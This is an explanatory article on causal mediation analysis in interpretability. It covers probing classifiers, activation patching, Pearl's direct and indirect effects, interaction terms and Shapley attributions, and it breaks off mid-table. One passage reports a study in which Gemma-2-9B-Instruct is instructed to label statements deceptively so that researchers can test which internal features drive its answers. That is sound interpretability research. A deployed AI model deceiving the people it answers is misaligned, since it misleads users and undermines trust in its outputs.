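# Causal mediation analysis in interpretability: measuring one feature's influence by corrupting all the others

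## Background: measuring one part's share in a model's output

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland set out its basic quantities in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them a general form in 2001. Since about 2020, researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have applied these methods to language models. The cause is then the input text, the outcome is the model's answer, and the intermediate variable is some part of the network.

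Interpretability researchers use causal mediation analysis to measure how much one feature contributed to a model's answer. A feature, in the broad sense, is any part of the model's input or internal state that an analyst treats as one unit, such as a word, a neuron or a larger component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may have depended on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The reply looks the same either way, but a model that relies on the representation of toxicity is much more likely to behave well on untested requests.

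### Why finding information is not enough

An obvious first step is to check whether the model contains the information in question, usually with a probing classifier. Researchers feed text to the model, record its activations (the numbers that a layer computes), and train a small second classifier to predict a property of the text from those numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from the model's internal layers. If the probe does well, those layers contain information about parts of speech. But the probe doesn't show whether the sentiment classification depends on that information, because it is trained without using the model's classifications.

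Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could recover information that a model's task didn't require. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three classes apart. A probe then recovered tense from one of the trained models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. The automatic sorting by tense was only about 89% accurate, so some present-tense sentences will have slipped in, but that hardly explains two nearly identical scores. Most of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the simplest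 model started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. These models were small and of a kind that predates today's, but the finding that a network can carry information its task doesn't require does not depend on size.

A model uses a piece of information if its output would have been different had that information been different. Testing this requires changing the information and running the model again, and researchers who did so got mixed results. Belinkov reports that when Mario Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's activations in the direction a probe suggested, the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so in that case the probe had found something the model used. Yanai Elazar and colleagues instead deleted properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, and found that removing a property could do little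 harm to the model's performance even when the property was very easy to read from the activations.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that line up with a probe also affect the model's answer. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements True or False. They broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or latents, from a large learned set. They then ranked the latents twice, by how closely each lines up with a probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 latents in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally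 large set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output about five times as far as removing the shared ones.

Part of that contrast arises because the shared latents were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%. So probe-only latents also affect the answer, but a latent's weight in a probe is a poor guide to how much it does so, and showing this required an intervention.

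### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Equations determine each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and zero otherwise. How well done the meat gets depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. The flame is a mediator because it lies on the path from the gas level to how well done the meat gets.

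An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. In the equations, this means replacing the line for that variable with a constant and leaving every other line unchanged. One could intervene on the flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the knob stays where it was, because the change follows only the arrows that lead away from the flame. Observing a low flame, by contrast, would be evidence that someone had turned the knob down. Papers on causality often write an intervention with a "do", as in do(flame = low), to distinguish it from an observation.

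A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some variable had taken another value, such as "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare." We evaluate it by keeping the actual circumstances (knob on high, igniter pressed, meat on the grill), intervening to set the flame to low, and working out the rest from the equations.

Measuring one part's share in an outcome is hard outside computers because nobody knows the equations that govern the system and nobody can run the same events twice. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and researchers never see the other outcome. Neural networks have neither problem. Mueller and colleagues point out that a network's computation graph, the list of operations that turn input into output, is its full causal graph. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, add that researchers can measure and change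 every variable in it exactly, which nobody can do with weather or a brain.

One example is a network small enough to follow by hand, which takes two positive numbers and returns the larger. One hidden unit computes the first number minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. Each outputs zero if its result would be negative. A third unit adds the two numbers, and the network's output is half the sum of all three units. For the inputs 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. Counterfactuals about this network can be calculated with certainty. If the first unit were set to zero and the other two kept their values, the output would be 4.

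A large model differs from this one in having billions of such equations. Geiger and colleagues grant that in a sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about it, and that these facts explain nothing to a human reader. Researchers still have to decide which units to group, which values to compare, and how to turn the comparison into a number.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this line of work are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, that starts as this vector. The model's layers then run in sequence, and each layer adds to every stream twice.

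The first addition comes from the attention heads. A layer usually has several, working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on, mixes information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. This is how information gets from one word to another. The second addition comes from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

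At any layer, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a plain sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for any fixed input comes close to multiplying by a constant. The components' effects on the answer do not necessarily add up, however, because changing the output of a head in an early layer changes the input to every later head and MLP, which may then add something different.

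After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

To measure a feature's share in an answer, researchers must express the answer as a number. The most common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of one possible answer minus the logit of another. For their True-or-False task, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the logit of "False" from the logit of "True". A positive result means that the model favours "True", and its size is the logarithm of how many times more probable "True" is than "False". The logit difference can change gradually even when the answer stays the same, and it is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. However, it leaves out the rest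 of the vocabulary, so it might hardly change even if an intervention damaged the model so badly that it produced some third token. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each removal, which it always did.

### Clean and corrupted inputs, and the two basic tests

A part's share in a model's output is always relative to some alternative. Interpretability researchers supply the alternative with a pair of inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is an altered version that does not. For a model that labels statements honestly, the clean input could be "Paris is in France", with a logit difference well in favour of "True", and the corrupted input could be "Paris is in Italy". The difference between the two outputs is the total effect. Running the model on both inputs gives each feature a clean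 value and a corrupted value, and an experimenter can copy either value into the other run. This is called activation patching. Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention.

Mueller and colleagues list several alternatives to taking replacement values from a second input, including averages over many inputs, a constant such as zero, and random noise. They warn that the choice strongly affects which components look influential. Suppose one attention head registers that the text is a statement to label True or False. Its value is much the same for France and for Italy, so swapping one value for the other does almost nothing, and the head gets a score near zero. Setting the head to zero removes everything it does, not just what differs between France and Italy, so the model may fail at the task altogether.

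With the two inputs in hand, there are two basic ways to test a feature.

- **Keep one feature clean and corrupt the rest.** The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted input, overwrites the chosen feature with its clean value, and measures how much of the clean output comes back. The result is the feature's isolation score.
- **Corrupt one feature and keep the rest.** The experimenter runs the model on the clean input, overwrites the chosen feature with its corrupted value, and measures how much of the output goes missing. The result is the feature's removal effect.

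When the feature sits in the middle of a network, the experimenter must decide how to treat the components after it. In ordinary activation patching, the experimenter overwrites the chosen feature and lets later layers respond to the change. One could also freeze all other components at their corrupted values. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency in this way: a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside the set is held at reference values. For a single head in an early layer, freezing is a far stricter test because it leaves only what the head adds directly to the final residual stream and removes its effects through later components.

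If the output is a sum with one term for each feature, keeping only one feature clean must give the same measure of its influence as corrupting only that feature. Switching a feature from corrupted to clean changes only its own term, so the output changes by the same amount whatever state the other features are in.

Without such a sum, the two tests can disagree, and the gas grill shows one way this happens. In the clean state, the gas is on and the igniter is pressed. In the corrupted state, neither is true. Turning on only the gas produces no flame, so the gas has an isolation score of zero. Removing only the gas from the clean state eliminates the whole flame, so its removal effect is as large as possible. The igniter gets the same two scores, so the two removal effects add up to twice the original flame.

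Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. Suppose two attention heads supply the same information and later layers need it only once. Either head alone restores the full answer, so both have high isolation scores. But both have removal effects of zero, because when one is corrupted the other still supplies the information. Redundancy is common in language models. Barez and colleagues name distributed representations and redundant pathways as the reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve together, even for whole sets of components. An experimenter who removed only one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, and would discover the mistake only by removing both together.

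## A drug, a headache and aspirin: Pearl's direct and indirect effects

A drug treats a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Part of the drug's effect on recovery is therefore direct, and part runs through aspirin. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) used this example to define the two parts. In interpretability, the treated patient corresponds to the clean input, the untreated patient to the corrupted input, and aspirin to a component inside the network.

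Some notation makes the definitions short. Let X be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. M is the patient's aspirin intake, so M(1) is the amount this patient would take with the drug and M(0) the amount without it. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Y(x, m) is the outcome if we set the treatment to x and the aspirin to m. If we set only the treatment and let the patient take aspirin as usual, the outcome is Y(x), which is the same as Y(x, M(x)). The total effect is then

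total effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

For a single patient, this is 1 if the drug causes recovery, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it prevents recovery. For a population, we average over patients and get a difference in recovery rates.

### Holding aspirin fixed

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, given how patients use aspirin now, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during the treatment needs something else, namely how well the drug works with aspirin and how well it works without. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect. It compares treatment with no treatment while aspirin stays at a level m that the experimenter picks:

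controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

This effect can differ between levels of aspirin. Researchers can estimate its average at each level by randomly assigning both the drug and the aspirin in a trial.

Comparing treated and untreated patients who happened to take the same amount of aspirin can give a wrong estimate of the drug's direct effect. An untreated patient who takes aspirin has a headache for some other reason, perhaps a more severe illness, while a treated patient's headache may come only from the drug. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that adjusting for the intermediate variable (here, aspirin), then the most common way to estimate direct effects, can give biased answers.

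Now suppose the manufacturer finds a way to make the drug without the headaches and wants to know whether it will still work. No single level of aspirin describes the patients who will take the new version. They will still get ordinary headaches, some of them often and some never, and will take aspirin accordingly. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would be wrong for the same reason. The manufacturer wants the effect of the drug when each patient takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. This is the natural direct effect:

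natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)

Pearl's other example is discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring directly, or indirectly by affecting qualifications. Discrimination cases concern only the direct effect. In 1996 a US appeals court held that the question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. In Pearl's notation, X is the applicant's sex, which changes from male to female, M is the applicant's qualifications, and Y is the hiring decision. The natural direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

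The court's phrase "everything else" refers to the qualifications applicants really have, so the natural effect fits it better than a controlled one. An employer might prefer men among poorly qualified applicants but treat well-qualified men and women equally. The controlled direct effect would then be zero at high qualifications and negative at low ones, and a court that used it would have to choose a level. The natural direct effect avoids this choice by averaging over the qualifications of the men who applied.

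### Why the indirect effect needs a nested counterfactual

Holding the mediator, aspirin, fixed stops the drug's indirect effect and lets an experimenter measure the direct effect alone. No variable can be fixed to isolate the indirect effect in the same way. Fixing the treatment stops both effects, since nothing then changes the aspirin. Stopping only the direct effect would require blocking the arrow that runs straight from the drug to recovery, and there is no variable on that arrow to fix. For this reason there is no controlled indirect effect, and Pearl's 2000 book had treated the idea of an indirect effect as lacking operational meaning.

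His solution was to leave the patient untreated but change the aspirin to the amount the patient would have taken if treated:

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)

The term Y(0, M(1)) is a nested counterfactual, meaning one that contains another. We first suppose that the patient gets the drug and work out the aspirin intake, M(1). Then we suppose instead that the patient doesn't get the drug, set the aspirin to that amount, and work out whether the patient recovers. Any change must come from the aspirin, because the drug itself is absent in this second step. In the terms used for networks, this is the mediator's isolation score.

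In the hiring case, the natural indirect effect is how much the hiring of men would change if they had women's qualifications but employers still knew they were men. Pearl applies it to a law that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex. If employers have no other way of telling, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must come through qualifications, so the indirect effect can be used to predict its size before the law takes effect. In Pearl's commercial example, a firm gets only a decision's direct effect if it hides the decision from a competitor. If it instead bluffs the competitor into believing in a decision it hasn't carried out, it gets only the indirect effect, through the competitor's reaction.

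### Two patients who take aspirin only when treated

The direct and indirect effects can add up to less or more than the total effect, as two patients show. Both take aspirin if they get the drug and not otherwise, so M(1) = 1 and M(0) = 0. Neither recovers without any treatment, and both recover when they get the drug and take aspirin, so the total effect for each is 1.

**Both needed.** This patient, whom Pearl describes, recovers only with the drug and aspirin together.

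- The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0 − 0 = 0, because the drug does nothing without aspirin.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0 − 0 = 0, because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

So the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. The controlled direct effect is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a more biological version from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two work against the disease only in combination.

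**Either enough.** This patient recovers with the drug, with aspirin or with both.

- The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Here the two effects add up to 2, twice the total.

The missing or surplus amount is the interaction effect. It is the outcome with both changes, minus the outcomes with each change alone, plus the outcome with neither:

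interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

If both the drug and the aspirin are needed, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding the interaction to the two separate effects gives the correct total in both cases, since 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The interaction is positive when the drug and the aspirin together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they have a smaller one, as with two attention heads that supply the same information.

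Pearl's Theorem 3 gives a relation that holds whether or not there is an interaction. The total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change:

total effect (0 to 1) = natural indirect effect (0 to 1) − natural direct effect (1 to 0)

The reverse change withdraws the drug from a treated patient but keeps the aspirin at the amount taken under treatment. Its direct effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1). If recovery requires both the drug and aspirin, the patient no longer recovers, so the reverse direct effect is 0 − 1 = −1, and the theorem gives 0 − (−1) = 1. If either is enough, the patient still recovers on aspirin alone, so the reverse direct effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and the theorem gives 1 − 0 = 1. Both results equal the total effect.

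To prove this, we subtract Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1) from Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0). The nested terms cancel, leaving Y(1) − Y(0). This corresponds to going from the untreated to the treated patient in two steps, adding the aspirin first and then the drug. The indirect effect is the change from adding the aspirin when the drug is absent. The reverse direct effect is the change from removing the drug when the aspirin is present. In the second half of Pearl's theorem, the drug comes first and the aspirin second, so the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change.

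In a linear model, the order of the steps makes no difference. Suppose aspirin intake is M = a + bX and the outcome, now a continuous health score, is Y = cX + dM. Giving the drug with aspirin unchanged adds c, whatever the amount of aspirin. Changing the aspirin from a to a + b adds bd, with or without the drug. Reversing either change flips the sign of its effect, so the minus sign in Theorem 3 becomes a plus, and the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect, c + bd.

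The direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total effect if we add a term eXM, so that each unit of aspirin makes the drug more effective. The natural direct effect becomes c + ea, because an untreated patient already takes some aspirin. The natural indirect effect remains bd. The total effect is now c + ea + bd + be, where the extra be is the interaction. This term disappears only if the aspirin doesn't alter the drug's effect (e = 0) or the drug doesn't alter aspirin use (b = 0).

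### Where to count the interaction

Robins and Greenland had already dealt with the interaction nine years before Pearl's paper by defining two versions of each effect. The pure version leaves the interaction out and the total version includes it. The pure direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin at its untreated level, and the total direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin at its treated level. Likewise, the pure indirect effect is the effect of the change in aspirin on an untreated patient, and the total indirect effect is its effect on a treated patient. An exact sum needs one of each kind:

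total effect = pure direct + total indirect

total effect = total direct + pure indirect

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, gave the interaction a term of its own:

total effect = pure direct + pure indirect + interaction

A population example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 20% of patients recover with neither drug nor aspirin, 30% with aspirin alone, 40% with the drug alone and 70% with both. A quarter of untreated patients and three quarters of treated patients take aspirin. For now, assume that patients' aspirin habits are unrelated to how they respond to either medicine. The recovery rate is 22.5% without the drug and 62.5% with it, so the total effect is 40 percentage points.

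The drug adds 20 points for patients without aspirin and 40 for patients with it. Weighting these gains by aspirin use among untreated patients gives a pure direct effect of 25 points. The pure indirect effect is 5 points, because aspirin alone adds 10 points and the drug raises aspirin use by 50 percentage points. The remaining 10 points of the drug's 40-point benefit come from the interaction between the drug and aspirin. The share of the benefit that runs through aspirin is therefore 12.5% (5 of 40 points) using the pure indirect effect, or 37.5% (15 of 40) using the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. Both figures are valid. If the manufacturer removes the headaches, the drug's benefit falls by 15 points. If doctors instead give untreated patients the aspirin they would have taken on the drug, recovery rises by 5 points.

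VanderWeele later divided the pure direct effect as well, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes. One part is the controlled direct effect at a reference level of the mediator. The other is the reference interaction, the extra effect due to some patients' mediators being above that level even without treatment. If the reference level is no aspirin, the 25 points consist of 20 points the drug would achieve if nobody took aspirin, and 5 points from patients who take aspirin anyway and so get more out of the drug.

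The term "natural indirect effect" now has two meanings. Pearl's natural indirect effect is Robins and Greenland's pure indirect effect. But in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a study of activation patching, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) cite Pearl for the term and use it for the total indirect effect. They explain in a footnote that they follow VanderWeele in keeping the treatment switched on because this matches noising, the more common way of patching a network, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and measures the pure indirect effect.

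| Difference | Pearl | Robins and Greenland; VanderWeele | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | pure direct effect |
| Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure indirect effect (denoising) |
| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, sign flipped | total indirect effect | natural indirect effect (noising) |
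| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | natural direct effect of the reverse change, sign flipped | total direct effect | no separate name |
| Total effect minus both pure effects | no separate name | mediated interaction | interaction (INT) |

The two meanings give opposite results for both patients. If both medicines are needed, aspirin's natural indirect effect is 0 in Pearl's sense and 1 in the 2026 sense. If either is enough, the effect is 1 in Pearl's sense and 0 in the 2026 sense. A reader who sees the term in a paper on language models therefore needs to know which run the experimenters started from.

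### Switching off paths

With more than one mediator, there are more than two routes from cause to outcome, and a researcher may want the effect along just one of them, which Pearl's path-specific effect measures. Suppose X affects Z, W and Y, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y, and we want only the effect that passes from X to Z to W to Y. We change the inputs to each equation rather than fixing Z or W, because both must change for X to affect Y along this path. The equation for Z gets the new value of X. The equation for W gets the new Z but the old X. The equation for Y gets the new W but the old Z and the old X. The resulting change in Y is the path-specific effect.

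An arrow that we switch off this way still carries the value it had before the change. The natural direct effect is the effect of the change when only the arrow from treatment to outcome stays on, and the natural indirect effect is the effect when only that arrow is off. A later section describes path patching, which applies the same procedure to language models.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments on a population can determine such an effect. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might want to know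 how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This means switching off the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Avin and colleagues proved that no set of experiments on these variables can answer this question, although experiments can answer the same question about painkillers.

Pneumonia causes the difference because it affects survival both directly, along an arrow that is on, and through antibiotics, along a path that is off. The calculation therefore needs two values of pneumonia for the same patient, the value with AZT for the direct arrow and the value without AZT for the antibiotics. Such a variable is now called a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has one value along one path and a different value along another. Headaches are not a recanting witness, since they affect survival only through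 painkillers.

A simplified case shows why experiments cannot help. Suppose half of all patients would get pneumonia with AZT, and half would get it without. Patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia, and they die only if they have pneumonia and no antibiotics. AZT may make no difference to who gets pneumonia, or it may reverse who gets it, so that those who would have stayed well fall ill and vice versa. Under either hypothesis, a trial finds pneumonia in half of each group, and further experiments that assign pneumonia or antibiotics cannot separate the two either. Now suppose each patient gets AZT, but takes antibiotics only if they would have taken them without AZT. If AZT makes no difference to who gets pneumonia, everyone who is ill has antibiotics and all the patients survive. If AZT reverses who gets it, half of the patients have pneumonia and no antibiotics, and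 they die.

Avin and colleagues showed that, in causal graphs without hidden common causes, only a recanting witness makes a path-specific effect unidentifiable in this sense. Ordinary natural effects in such graphs avoid the problem because only the treatment must take two values, and the experimenter sets it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that recanting witnesses occur throughout a transformer, because the residual stream carries earlier components' output around whichever component an experimenter patches.

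Extra paths also increase the number of versions of each effect. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from cause to outcome. A researcher measuring the effect along one path must set each of the other three on or off, so each effect has eight versions. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* labels these versions with strings of zeros and ones and warns that the effects measured with all other paths off do not generally add up to the total effect. With only two paths, there is one other path to set, which gives Robins and Greenland's pure and total effects.

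### One patient, treated and untreated

Y(0, M(1)) is the outcome a patient would have without the drug but with the aspirin intake they would have had on it. Medical researchers never observe this outcome. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient gets the drug in one period and no drug in another, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, object that the quantity joins two logically incompatible states. All causal inference has to estimate unobserved outcomes, but ordinarily these are outcomes the patient could have had, whereas no patient could be untreated and also have the aspirin intake that treatment causes.

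Researchers who estimate natural effects from data need four assumptions, which Naimi and colleagues list. After allowing for the variables the study has measured, there must be

- no common cause of treatment and outcome,
- no common cause of mediator and outcome,
- no common cause of treatment and mediator, and
- no consequence of the treatment that affects both mediator and outcome.

Controlled direct effects need only the first two. Randomising the drug secures the first and the third, but not the second or the fourth.

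The fourth belongs to what the literature calls cross-world independence. For the natural direct effect, it requires that M(0), the aspirin a patient would take without the drug, gives no information about Y(1, m), the outcome with the drug and a set amount of aspirin. Under these assumptions Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect, in its simplest form, is a weighted average of controlled effects:

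natural direct effect = sum over m of [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] × P(m | X = 0)

Here E(Y | X = 1, m) is the average outcome among treated patients with aspirin intake m, and P(m | X = 0) is the share of untreated patients with that intake. The 25-point figure above came from this formula, so the example had to assume that aspirin habits are unrelated to how patients respond. If the patients who take aspirin without the drug are also those the drug helps least, the true figure is lower.

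The assumption fails if there is a recanting witness, a variable that the drug affects and that in turn affects both aspirin use and recovery. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes headaches and slows recovery. The natural effects then require blood pressure to have its value with the drug when it affects recovery, but its value without the drug when it affects aspirin use. Measuring blood pressure doesn't help, because no patient has both values at once. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2024) calls such variables pervasive in practice and concludes that natural effects can seldom be identified from data. A test can show whether a particular variable is a recanting witness, but it can't rule out an unmeasured one.

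Critics also complain that nobody could discover the error. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, constructed a case in which Pearl's model gives the wrong natural direct effect but correctly predicts the result of every experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome, so no such experiment would reveal the mistake. They also showed that weaker assumptions give a range of possible values for the natural direct effect, and that this range can be fairly narrow. They do not treat untestability as decisive. Many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical, and experiments also rest on untestable assumptions, for example that assigning a treatment has no effect except through the treatment itself.

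The other complaint is that natural effects are no use for policy. Naimi and colleagues give the example of women on hormone replacement therapy, who see doctors more often, have more mammograms and so have more breast cancers detected. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give each woman who is not on the therapy exactly the mammograms she would have had on it. Naimi and colleagues recommend controlled direct effects instead. Defenders reply that natural effects reveal mechanisms, which are worth knowing even where no policy follows directly. Pearl's examples of the manufacturer and the rule for employers are meant as counterexamples to the complaint about policy, since both remove an arrow from the causal diagram without fixing a variable.

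Robins and Richardson show that such examples add variables to the original model. In the drug case, suppose the pill contains one ingredient that fights the disease and another that causes headaches. Removing the second ingredient is an ordinary intervention on a variable that the original graph left out. If the first ingredient doesn't affect aspirin use, and the second affects recovery only through aspirin, then the effect of the improved pill equals the natural direct effect of the original drug. A future trial could test this by giving some patients the improved pill. Researchers can also estimate the effect from existing data, even though every past patient took both ingredients or neither. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) developed this idea into a general theory without nested counterfactuals. They proved that under Pearl's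 model the theory stays closely tied to his approach, except where there is a recanting witness.

This settles the manufacturer's case but leaves the mammogram question open. When researchers can name the two ingredients, the natural direct effect predicts the result of a real experiment. Otherwise it depends on an assumption that nobody can check. Robins and Richardson themselves discuss a variant of Pearl's scenario in which the required intervention is much harder to accept.

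Other researchers have changed the definition to avoid the assumption. Liu and colleagues review five alternatives. The simplest to describe is the randomised interventional effect, which replaces each patient's own M(1) with an amount of aspirin drawn at random from the amounts that similar patients take under treatment. Researchers can estimate it even if a recanting witness is present, provided they have measured the relevant common causes. But it can be positive even when no patient has an indirect effect. Suppose the drug makes half of the patients take aspirin, which does nothing for them, while aspirin would cure the other half, who never take it. Nobody recovers because of aspirin that the drug made them take. But under the random draw, some of the patients whom aspirin would cure receive it, so the estimated indirect effect is positive.

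In a network, an experimenter can record M(1) in one run and insert it into the other. This lets them compute the interaction without any cross-world assumption.

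## Two words in a review: keeping one feature, removing one feature, and interactions

Take a model that scores the sentiment of film reviews, with positive numbers for praise, and a review that reads "not bad". The two words are the features, and corrupting a word means putting a neutral placeholder in its position. That leaves four possible runs, shown here with invented scores:

| Words kept | Score (invented) |
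|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" only | −0.5 |
| "bad" only | −3 |
| both | 1.5 |

The total effect is 1.5. The isolation scores are −0.5 for "not" and −3 for "bad". Removing "not" from the full review lowers the score from 1.5 to −3, so its removal effect is 4.5. Removing "bad" lowers the score from 1.5 to −0.5, so its removal effect is 2. The interaction effect is 1.5 − (−0.5) − (−3) + 0 = 5.

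A third measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. If "not" comes first, it adds −0.5 and "bad" then adds 2. If "bad" comes first, it adds −3 and "not" then adds 4.5. The averages are 2 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad".

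| Measure | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation score | −0.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Removal effect | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The effect of "bad" on this review's score is −3, +2 or −0.5, depending on the measure, and all three values are correct. "Bad" lowers the score by 3 when "not" is absent but raises it by 2 when "not" is present, because "not" alone sounds mildly negative and "not bad" is mild praise. The Shapley value, −0.5, is the average of these two effects. The effect of "not" also changes sign, from −0.5 when measured in isolation to +4.5 when measured by removing it.

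### One formula behind the three measures

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, showed that all three measures are weighted sums of the same terms. Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S are clean and all others are corrupted, ∅ for the empty set and N for the set of all features. Then

isolation score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

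The Möbius transform gives every group of features a term of its own. With |S| for the number of features in S, the term is

m(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × [v(T) − v(∅)]

For a single feature, m is the isolation score. For a pair, it is the interaction effect, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). For a larger group, it is what the group adds beyond the terms of all its smaller subgroups. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, and for two or three mediators it matches the mediated interaction that VanderWeele and others had defined.

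The terms of all the groups add up to the total effect, so nothing is left over. The three measures differ only in which terms they count and how much of each:

isolation score of i = m({i})

removal effect of i = sum of m(T) over all groups T that contain i

Shapley value of i = sum of m(T) / |T| over all groups T that contain i

The full output contains every term, and corrupting feature i removes exactly the terms of the groups that include i. The removal formula therefore sums those terms. The Shapley value uses the same terms but divides each one equally among its group's members.

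With only two features, the Shapley value is always halfway between the isolation score and the removal effect. With three or more, it need not be. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a network that decides whether a picture shows a study room. A book adds 3 to the score, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add a further 2. If all three objects are in the picture, the measures are:

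| Measure | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
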